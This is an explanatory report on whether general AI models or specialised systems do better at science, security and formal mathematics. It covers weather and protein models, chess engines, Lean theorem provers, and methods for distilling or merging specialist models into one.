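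These figures don't separate the effect of specialising from the quality of the underlying general model. Google published a better comparison for the previous version. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, report a test on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With a fixed number of calls, the specialised variant found 55 confirmed problems and the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older and more expensive model, found 36. Google left out newer rivals because their safeguards made them refuse the task. Fine-tuning added about 17%, a worthwhile gain but a small one compared with what the general model found without it.

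### Data that is not text

Some scientific data is hard to fit into a language model's input. Many AI weather models use a global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, which gives about a million points. With 80 measurements at each point, such as temperature and wind at several heights, one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 80 million numbers. As text, it would be far too long for a language model to process at once.

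Specialised models do very well on this data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics simulation in February 2025. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which makes a forecast in under a minute on one chip, while a physics simulation would take hours on a supercomputer.

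Biology has similar cases. In June 2025, a group at MIT and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with a drug-like molecule, and how tightly the two bind. Its developers reported that its binding estimates approached the accuracy of detailed physics simulations with about a thousandth of the computation. The same month, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGenome, which takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how a mutation will affect the activity of genes. It matched or beat the best outside models on 24 of 26 tests of such predictions.

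All these comparisons were with physics simulations or other specialised models. None included a language model, which suggests that people in these fields rate its chances as low but doesn't measure how well one would do. There is strong evidence that a general model should call a weather model today, but weaker evidence that the two have to stay separate. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned by predicting the next letter across 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which is almost exactly how a language model learns from text. A developer could add the same DNA to a general model's training. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much learning transfers between domains and on the cost of running a huge model for a job that a small one already does.

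### Search over huge numbers of positions

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary computer. A language model that reasons in words might consider a few dozen in the same time, and it can lose track of where the pieces are.

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, held a chess tournament for eight general language models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. The chess program Stockfish is rated above 3600 on the lists for chess programs. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2,400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a million games. Ratings for people and programs use different scales, so the exact figure means little, but the gap is clearly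 very large.

The models in that tournament are now old, and newer ones may play far better. That would hardly affect the argument for delegation, because Stockfish is free and runs on a phone. Even if a language model matched Stockfish, using it to work out the moves would waste money.

Chess is an especially favourable case, though, because an engine can generate and score a new position almost instantly. A security researcher looking for flaws in a browser has a huge space of possible paths through the code but no quick way to score each one, which is why Google uses a small language model there instead of an engine. Popa and Flynn describe a system that calls 3.5 Flash Cyber many times on different paths and then combines the findings into one report. In research mathematics the space is larger still, and it is often unclear what the possible next moves are. A formal search system such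 as AlphaProof could help prove a lemma that a general model has already stated precisely, but choosing the lemma is a different kind of search.

### Who is still building specialised mathematics systems

Harmonic, a startup that Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded in 2023, built Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. The company chose formal mathematics because it offers "an unambiguous standard of correctness and a rich feedback signal for learning", according to the summary of Achim's talk in SoS-VO's *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*. Stony Brook University's *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here* reports that Aristotle combines a Lean proof search, a system that reasons informally and proposes lemmas, and a separate geometry solver.

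Harmonic's founders also expect skill in mathematics to transfer to science and engineering, according to *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, by their investor Sequoia Capital. If they are right, their specialised system should gradually become a general one. So far the company has expanded into a related market where customers pay for guarantees. In October 2026 it announced that Aristotle could verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

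Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, gives the most developed argument for specialising in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*. She argues that Lean provides a stronger training signal than a statistical guess about whether a prose proof is right. Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data the company can trust, and later proofs can build on it. Hong also suggested that the large laboratories were not training their models to write Lean directly. In an interview the year before, TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), she had said that far more ordinary computer code than formal mathematics was available for training.

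The first two of these reasons are sound, but any laboratory can act on them. The claim about Lean became less convincing within months. In August OpenAI's Astra formalised its own ten results, and in September Anthropic said that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as The Indian Express reports. Latent Space had supported the claim about Lean with a test of writing programs with proofs of correctness, on which Axiom scored 99% and o3 scored 4.9%, but o3 was by then more than a year old.

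Axiom still trains its own models, but it increasingly says that it isn't competing with general ones. When OpenAI announced its disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May, Axiom's founding mathematician, Ken Ono, called his company's work "complementary, but different", according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Axiom was pairing readable papers with formal proofs, and five journals had accepted the results. In November it announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes the aim as a verified foundation that AI agents can rely on. That would make Axiom a supplier of tools to general models, as the delegation view predicts.

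The two kinds of system are already building on each other's results. Nine days after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, Axiom published an extension of the method to two large classes of number fields. Inc. Russia notes that the formal proof takes three published theorems as axioms and that outside experts have not yet fully reviewed it. People decided who should do what in this case, but on the delegation view a general model would eventually decide.

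Mistral AI says it built Leanstral for reasons of cost and openness. Anyone can download the weights, and the company reports that the model found five previously unknown bugs in 57 software repositories. But Leanstral belongs to the general Mistral Small 4 family and accepts images as well as text, according to *Mistral AI lance Leanstral 1.5*. Like Google's Cyber models, it is a specialised variant of a general model, so most of its training cost is shared with a product that has many other uses. Adapting a general model seems a more durable way to specialise than starting from scratch, since each new general model provides a better starting point.

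Google has another reason to keep a separate variant, which is to control who can use its security abilities. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber has looser safeguards than the public model, and Google offers it only to trusted defenders such as governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Google might therefore keep two versions even if the public model became just as good at security work.

In China the main motive for building specialised models is national. On 11 October 2026 the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau launched an alliance of eight institutions at Tsinghua University, with about 1,000 researchers. Its aims include homegrown models for mathematical research, according to City News Service's *Yau Mathematics and AI Lab Alliance Launched at Tsinghua University*. Yau said that Chinese models serve ordinary users well but are far behind the leading American systems in scientific work, according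 to UA.News' *Beijing creates mathematicians’ alliance for AI research*. That is a good reason to want a domestic system but a weak reason to think a specialised one would be better, since the American systems he compared them with include general models.

### Is a model with a checker still one model?

Supporters of one general model can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a checker contributes no ideas. On this view, a system that calls Lean is no more a team of specialists than a mathematician with a calculator is. Even Rethlas is mostly a general model by this standard, because GPT-5.4 does the planning, proving and informal checking, and the specialised part is a search engine.

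The reply works for checkers and libraries, but not for Stockfish or a weather model, which produce the answer themselves. So it helps to ask which system produced the answer, rather than whether the model called a tool.

A substitution test would measure this. Researchers would take a system in which a general model calls a trained prover and replace the prover with more attempts by the general model, keeping the checker and the total budget the same. If the system then solved fewer problems, the prover was contributing something the general model could not supply within that budget. The comparison between Rethlas and GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't isolate the prover's contribution in this way, because the model, the instructions and the tools all changed together.

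Another test would make the specialised tools optional. A laboratory could give successive versions of its general model access to the same prover or solver and measure the share of final answers that include a step supplied by the tool. If general models are absorbing specialised systems, that share should fall with each version. If it stayed level, or rose because newer models were better at choosing when to call the tool, that would favour delegation. The results could easily differ by field, with the share falling for proofs and staying near 100% for weather forecasts.

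Both tests get harder to interpret when the general model writes the specialised program itself. o3 already did a simple version of this when it wrote slow programs to check its fast ones. A model that can write a decent solver in a few minutes, use it and discard it still delegates the computing, but nobody has to build or sell the solver in advance. This would threaten companies whose product is mainly clever software. A weather model is harder to replace, because that would also take decades of observations and a separate training run.

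## The case for training specialists and merging them

On the third view, specialisation is a stage in training a general model. The developer makes several copies of one model and trains each as a specialist in one kind of task, such as mathematics, software repair or web search. The developer then combines what the specialists learned into a single set of weights and releases only the merged model.

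One reason to train specialists first and then merge them is that different tasks need different training. A maths problem needs one answer and a quick check, while a software task may need dozens of steps on a simulated computer and then a run of tests. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *MOPD* that separate training also makes a laboratory easier to run. (Most of them work at Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that trains its own language models.) Each team can choose its own rewards and settings, and all the teams can work at once. If one team has to restart its training, the others carry on, whereas in a joint run everybody has to start again. These advantages in managing people and computers would hold even if a network could learn everything equally well together.

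Developers combine specialists mainly by training a model on their outputs, by on-policy distillation or by merging their weights. The main alternative is to train a single model from start to finish by reinforcement learning on all the domains, either mixed together or one after another.

### Training on the specialists' outputs

In distillation, the model that learns is called the student and the model it learns from is the teacher. The simplest kind works like this:

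1. Each specialist answers a large number of prompts from its own domain.
2. The developer discards the answers that a checker rejects.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

This method needs only text from the teacher, so the teacher can have a different architecture or belong to another company. The teacher also need not be a neural network. In principle, a developer could teach a language model geometry by training it on proofs from a symbolic engine, which has no weights to merge.

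The best-known example dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it directly by reinforcement learning. The difference shows how much a small model can gain from a strong teacher's text. But R1 was a single teacher, so the result doesn't show whether one student can learn the skills of several specialists.

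The main weakness of training a student on teacher-written text is exposure bias. During training, the student always continues text that a teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it makes a mistake that the teacher rarely makes, it has seen few examples of how to recover, and the errors can build up. This probably matters most on long tasks.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids exposure bias by training the student on text that it has written itself. The specialists only score it. One round goes as follows:

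1. The developer draws prompts from all the domains.
2. The student writes an answer to each.
3. The software sends each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain.
4. At every position in the answer, the specialist computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Ma and colleagues minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

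L(θ) = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) log( S(v) / T(v) ) ]

θ stands for the student's weights, y for an answer the student has written, and |y| for the number of tokens in it. The first sum runs over the positions t in the answer and the second over every token v in the vocabulary. S(v) is the student's probability that v is the next token at position t, given the prompt and the answer so far. T(v) is the teacher's probability for v at the same point. E is the average over prompts and the student's answers to them.

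Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence there is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher. A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote, with a reward of log T − log S, where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. The reward would be +0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. Both versions score every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

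The divergence is "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. It penalises the student heavily for producing tokens that the teacher would hardly ever write, but only lightly for dropping one of the teacher's less common alternatives. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists, argues that merging needs this because the student concentrates on the teacher's most confident predictions. *Micius-Flash* (2026), however, combines four specialists using the forward divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability.

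Developers also disagree about the version that needs less computation, which scores only the written token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so DeepSeek compares the probabilities of the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Ma and colleagues got slightly better results from scoring only the written token than from using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also reports that the method was stable enough. Both Ma's team and the Intern team had trained their teachers from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) as the student, and both think this helped.

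To test how much a common origin matters, Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger outside model that was better at mathematics. With the lower-compute version, the student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, about where it had been before learning from any specialist. With the 64-token version, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9%. The student's initial divergence from the outside model was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from the specialist, so the outside model's feedback on the student's tokens was mostly negative.

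Distillation can still work when the teacher is larger than the student. Meta trained its small Muse Glimmer model by on-policy distillation from the larger Muse Spark, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that this consistently improved the reinforcement learning that followed. But Muse Spark is a general model, and Meta was copying its abilities into a smaller model rather than merging specialists, so the use of distillation does not by itself show that a developer is merging specialists.

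Another limit is that someone must decide which teacher scores each prompt. That is easy for a contest problem, but a request to search for a theorem, apply it and write a program may belong to three domains at once. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to choose teachers, weight them and resolve conflicts between them as decisions that every such system has to make.

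### Weight merging

In weight merging, the developer adds up the changes that each specialist's training made:

θ = θ₀ + Σλᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the starting model's weights, θᵢ the weights of specialist i, and λᵢ a number that sets how much of that specialist's change to keep. If there are n specialists and every λᵢ is 1/n, the result is their plain average. Choosing other values is called task arithmetic.

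Imagine a model with only two parameters:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 1 |
| Maths specialist | 5 | −1 |
| Coding specialist | −1 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 2 |

Training in maths raised the first parameter by 4 and lowered the second by 2. Training in coding lowered the first by 2 and raised the second by 4. Averaging the two specialists leaves each parameter only 1 higher than before training, because it halves the increase to 2 and half of the other specialist's decrease cancels another 1.

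Setting both λs to 1 brings each parameter to 3. This undoes the halving, but the specialists' changes still conflict. Setting both to 2 brings each parameter to 5, which fully restores each specialist's main change, but the maths specialist had −1 for one of those parameters. No choice of λs can give the merged model both specialists' settings, because the specialists have different values for the same parameters.

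Ignoring the small decreases does not harm the merged model if they were accidental, but it may if they served a purpose. TIES-Merging, a refinement of the method, assumes they were accidental. It drops the smallest changes and, where specialists' changes go in opposite directions, keeps only those in the direction with the larger total.

The specialists need the same architecture and, in practice, a common starting point. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal parts in a different order, and averaging them would combine unrelated parts. The main advantage of weight merging is speed, since the developer can try many values of λ in the time one training run would take.

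### Reinforcement learning on mixed or successive domains

In mixed reinforcement learning, the developer trains one model on batches that mix prompts from every domain and scores each answer with its own domain's reward. No merging is needed, but the whole batch may have to wait for the slowest task, and progress in one domain can undo progress in another, which researchers call the see-saw effect. *Intern-S2-Preview* cites this kind of conflict as its reason for training one specialist in reasoning and another in agentic work (long tasks that involve using tools), then distilling them into one model.

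In successive (or cascaded) reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model on one domain at a time. Each stage can have its own settings, and the tasks within a stage take a similar amount of time. However, a later stage may cause the model to forget what it learned in an earlier one.

The order of the stages therefore matters, but Nvidia's experience suggests that there is no fixed rule for it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on human preferences first, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction following first because they found that training a model to follow exact instructions made people like its answers less, whereas later training on preferences hardly affected how well it followed instructions. They also found that a good order reduced forgetting but didn't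 eliminate it. For example, some stages shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics.

### A comparison of the methods

Ma and colleagues compared all these methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on a broad mix of data, then trained one specialist in each of three areas: mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model had, with 0% meaning no better than the starting model and 100% meaning as good as the specialist.

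| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Weight merging, task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Training on specialists' outputs | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Successive reinforcement learning | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Weight merging, plain average | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

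Training on outputs did worst in software engineering, where a task could take up to 50 rounds of interaction, as expected from exposure bias. Averaging the three specialists' weights kept almost exactly a third of their gains, as if each skill had shrunk in proportion to its weight changes. That may be a coincidence, since skills don't usually scale so neatly with weights.

The comparison favours on-policy distillation, but less strongly than the ranking suggests. Xiaomi's researchers developed this multi-teacher version of the method, and they tested successive training in only one order. The lead over mixed reinforcement learning is about six points and comes mostly from software. On AIME 2025, mixed reinforcement learning scored higher, 52.7% to 51.5%. Distillation also uses more samples than mixed training once the specialists' own training is included. Each specialist used roughly 150,000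 to 175,000 samples, and distillation then took about 25,000 to 30,000 more to reach the specialists' level in instruction following and in software. Mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain.

The researchers then repeated the cycle, training new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from the merged model and merging those as well. The average rose from 94% to 99% of the original specialists' gains. A developer could therefore train and merge new specialists with every new version.

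### What published models did

DeepSeek changed how it merged specialists between V3.2 and V4. *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, a Korean summary of the company's technical report on V3.2, lists specialists in mathematics, programming, logic, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and search. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on their outputs and then used mixed reinforcement learning. For V4, it replaced the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. Some of these teachers differed in how long they reasoned rather than in subject, because the finished model offers three levels of effort.

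*DeepSeek-V4* states that distillation avoids the losses that often come with weight merging or mixed training. DeepSeek already had a working mixed-training system when it switched to distillation, so its choice is some evidence for the claim. But the report's main results don't show how much of each specialist's skill the merged model retained, because they compare it with other companies' models and with V4 at other effort levels.

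Xiaomi published the scores that DeepSeek's tables lack. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 309 billion parameters that learned from specialists in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. On seven tests, the best teacher was a separately trained model:

| Test | Before merging | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
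| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom version | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The merged model beat its specialist on five of the seven, though mostly by less than a point. Merging may not have caused even these small gains, because Xiaomi by default combines the teacher's scores with an ordinary reward for correct answers. The method clearly failed on web search, where the merged model kept only about a third of the specialist's improvement. The search teacher was the only one of the seven that Xiaomi made by fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, which may have left it further from the student. The later paper by Ma and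 colleagues covers the same model but includes only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, so its table omits the search result and makes the method look more reliable.

On five further tests, the best teacher was the student itself before merging, so the aim there was only to avoid lowering its scores. Four of the five scores stayed within a point of the original or improved, but creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Xiaomi kept self-teaching in MiMo-V2.5, which also handles images. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a frozen copy of the student serves as the teacher on prompts where the other teachers would change the student's behaviour too much.

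GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use distillation for a different purpose, to repair damage from successive training stages. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final stage in which the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages, including one for reasoning and one for general tasks. Each teacher was the version of the model that performed best at a skill that later training had eroded. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Nvidia put distillation in the middle of the training sequence and used three teachers. One had learned human preferences, and another had finished the stages for instructions, tool use and science questions. The mathematics teacher was the starting checkpoint, which was already strong at mathematics.

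Yang and colleagues report that, in a test limited to mathematics, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0%, about the teacher's level, in 30 steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 91.0% in 25 steps. The finished model uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, yet it scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems, the same as the large systems from Google and OpenAI. A former gold medallist on the team graded the proofs, except for one long solution that a language model graded.

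The LongCat models, from the Chinese company Meituan, come closest to including formal proof. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes training specialists in science and mathematics, coding and agentic tasks in parallel, then merging them. It calls the result "nearly pareto-optimal", meaning that hardly any domain could improve without another getting worse. But the model learned formal reasoning before Meituan split off the specialists, so they all started from a model already trained in it.

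### Experts that are not specialists

Many of these models are mixture-of-experts networks. The name causes confusion because the "experts" are small blocks inside each layer. For every token, a component called the router picks a few blocks to run, and the rest stay idle. This lets a developer build a very large model without running all of it at once.

The smaller V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 43 layers, each with 256 of these experts and one more that is always active. Each layer uses six of the 256 for each token. The whole network has about 11,000 selectable experts, but none of them could answer a question alone. DeepSeek trained them together from the start and did not assign them to subjects such as algebra or poetry. Some may come to handle certain kinds of token more often as a by-product of training. The first three layers use hash routing, a fixed rule that picks experts based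 on the token's identity, so a comma goes to the same experts in those layers whether it appears in a proof or a recipe.

*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "expert" for the teachers it distils, each of which is a complete model. But when a company says its model contains hundreds of experts, it is describing the layout of the computation, and the model may or may not have been made by training and merging specialists.

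### How special the specialists are

Most of the specialists described here are general models with some extra training. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their starting checkpoint on every target domain before splitting it, and the specialists stayed close enough to it for distillation to work. AlphaGeometry 2 is very different, because Google DeepMind says it trained the system's language model from scratch on its own geometry language. The failed experiment with an outside teacher suggests that a separately built specialist would be hard to merge, except by training on its outputs. A company that sells a standalone prover could still contribute to general models, mainly by supplying training data.

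The third view is closer to the first than it seems, because the specialists start out as one general model. The disagreement between the two views may also shrink. In Xiaomi's comparison, mixed reinforcement learning achieved 88% of the specialists' gains, and Nvidia's team found that it could train some domains together without loss. If developers learn which domains to mix, the remaining reasons for separate training would be mostly managerial.

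There is little published evidence on whether skill in formal proof survives merging. None of the specialists that DeepSeek, Xiaomi, GLM-5's developers, Meituan or Nvidia name as teachers is a Lean prover. DeepSeek tested V4 in Lean and reports strong results, but the teacher domains it names are mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following. Nvidia's roughly 800,000 training samples on proof are in prose and came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this high-compute variant of V3.2 reached gold-medal level at the IMO. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that combines formal and general reasoning, so one set of weights can hold both. To test whether a prover's skill survives merging, a developer would have to train a Lean specialist from the same checkpoint as the others, merge them all, and publish its Lean scores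 before and after.

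## Formal theorem proving: general models against trained provers

AlphaProof solved half of the 2024 olympiad problems with a network that could only write Lean proofs. Two years later, general models run in fairly simple loops with Lean have solved research problems that AlphaProof failed to solve on its own. Yet in other tests, the same kind of model proves only about a tenth of university-level theorems.

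### How AlphaProof works

A Lean proof usually consists of tactics, short commands that each change what is left to prove. To show that 0 + n = n for every natural number n, a mathematician might start with the tactic `induction`. Lean then replaces the original goal with two others: the claim for 0, and the claim for n + 1 given that it holds for n. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Finding a proof means searching for a sequence of tactics that achieves this, with no fixed list of options at each step.

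Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof in *Nature* in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. The fine-tuned Gemini translated each of its million prose problems many times, which produced about 80 million Lean statements.
2. A proof network, a transformer with about 3 billion parameters, reads the current goals. It suggests tactics to try next and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
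3. A tree search tries the suggested tactics in Lean and spends most of its effort on the branches with the best estimates. When a tactic splits a goal in two, as `induction` does, the search has to finish both halves, so it judges the branch by the harder one.
4. During training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements, and the network learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

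For the hardest problems, the team added another round of training. A language model generated a huge number of variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on them while trying to solve the original. This is why it needed up to three days for some of the 2024 problems. A general language model normally works with fixed weights, so it can keep what it finds during an attempt only in its notes.

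### Trained weights and designed workflows

Unlike AlphaProof's network, later provers write out a plan in words. In ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5, one model writes a proof in prose and another turns it into a Lean outline made of lemmas. A prover trained by reinforcement learning to work with Lean then proves each lemma. Harmonic's Aristotle also pairs prose reasoning with a trained Lean search.

Systems like these are specialised in two ways. They are trained on Lean proofs, and they run in a workflow that prescribes how to plan a proof and divide up the work. A developer can also put a general model into an elaborate workflow, or a trained prover into a simple loop. If Seed-Prover beat a general model without such a workflow, the result would therefore not show whether the training or the workflow had helped.

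The distinction matters for the three views of where AI is heading. If a prover's trained weights still add something, developers have a reason to let a general model call one. If only the workflow helps, they can stop training provers but still have to build mathematical knowledge into the software around the model.

### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026 a team mostly from Google DeepMind published an experiment that varied both factors. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe four agents that all use Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model:

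| | Independent attempts | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | Basic loop | Evolutionary agent |
| Gemini with AlphaProof as a tool | Loop with AlphaProof | Full agent |

In the basic loop, Gemini edits a Lean file, and Lean compiles it after each turn and returns any error messages. If the proof still has gaps when the session ends, Gemini adds a comment with lessons from the attempt, and the next session starts from that file. When AlphaProof is available as a tool, Gemini can also send it an unfinished goal and get back a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

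Evolutionary search lets attempts build on one another through a shared database of partial proofs. Lean can't rank unfinished proofs by how promising they are, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The software converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to choose which partial proofs to develop.

The team ran the full agent on 353 open problems of Paul Erdős that had Lean statements. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the problems had been open for 56 years. The team then tried simpler systems on those nine, and the basic loop solved them all. AlphaProof on its own solved none, though the team ran it in tree-search mode, apparently without the practice on variants that it had used at the olympiad. The basic loop also solved none when it ran on smaller models, Gemini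 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The basic loop therefore needed a strong general model to find these proofs, but not weights trained for theorem proving or a designed workflow.

The full agent still had an advantage on two of the six problems detailed in the main paper. It was two to five times cheaper than either loop on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient on the other four. Problem 125 is about sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up a positive share of the whole numbers. The answer is no, and the full agent, using ten subagents per attempt, proved this in half of its attempts, while groups of ten basic attempts succeeded only 10% of the time.

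A log from problem 125 shows how AlphaProof could help. Gemini split the problem into four goals, and AlphaProof proved three. Gemini then classed the fourth as too large and broke it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof also proved. The delegation view predicts this division of labour. On problem 138, by contrast, adding AlphaProof to the basic loop made no clear difference, so the full agent's advantage there probably came from the evolutionary search. The published costs exclude about $60 per problem for AlphaProof's computing, but Tsoukalas and colleagues say that including it would not change the comparison beyond the margin of error.

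The experiment's main weakness is that the basic loop only attempted problems the full agent had already solved, so it had no chance to solve one the full agent had missed. It also had 100 attempts at each problem, so nobody knows how many of the nine it would have solved in a normal search through all 353. The team chose the full agent for that search because simple loops did badly on contest benchmarks when it was planning the work. It says language models have improved a lot since then.

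### h1 against trained provers

In October 2026 a team at Meta published a broader test. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, describe a simple harness of the same name that can run on different models. It works like this:

1. The model edits a Lean file in small steps. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and the goals that remain.
2. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof separately.
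3. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof has no gaps or added axioms.
4. If the check fails, a second call to a language model condenses the session into notes on what worked and what didn't. The model then continues from the current file with those notes.
5. The loop runs until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

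The h1 software doesn't plan the proof or divide it among agents, but its instructions advise the model to use the common strategy of breaking complicated proofs into lemmas.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of 100 problems on FATE-X, an algebra test at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. It also proved 78 of 100 research conjectures that already had prose solutions. It settled eight of 236 targets that a public collection listed as open, including two whose Lean statements the team had first corrected.

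The results with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, are better evidence on whether provers are worth training than those with GPT-5.6 Sol, an expensive frontier model. On FATE-X, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 problems with a spending limit of $14.35 per problem, compared with a published score of 34 for Mistral AI's trained prover, Leanstral 1.5. On the 100 known conjectures, it matched AlphaProof's score of 50 with an estimated limit of less than $0.30 per problem and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. These figures may understate its ability, because a configuration error had switched off the note-taking step. But Moalla and colleagues took the provers' scores from earlier publications, so the model and the provers were not compared on the same budget.

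They also ran Leanstral 1.5 inside h1, a fairer way to compare weights. On 100 problems from PutnamBench, Leanstral was the cheapest of three models for reaching any score up to 72. Above 72, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best choice, and it eventually solved 99. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper general model, was never the best value. This suggests a trained prover can still be worth using for easier theorems, even if a general model can prove more theorems overall. Leanstral's cost is an estimate based on the prices of its general relative, Mistral Small 4.

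### h1 against designed workflows

The Meta team compared h1 with several workflows that use general models:

- Goedel-Architect draws up a plan of lemmas and how they depend on each other, then assigns separate agents to prove them.
- Numina-Lean-Agent runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and can consult other models, including one that writes prose proofs.
- MerLean repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller ones.

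The following comparisons hold the main model fixed, or nearly so:

| Problems and model | Workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 of 672, $1.47 per problem | 598 of 672, $1.08 per problem |
| Five Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts, $317 per success | 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success |
| Putnam 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Numina without its prose prover: 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
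| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 of 23, $118 per success | 9 of 23, $44 per success |

The Putnam is a university contest, and FormalQualBench contains 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

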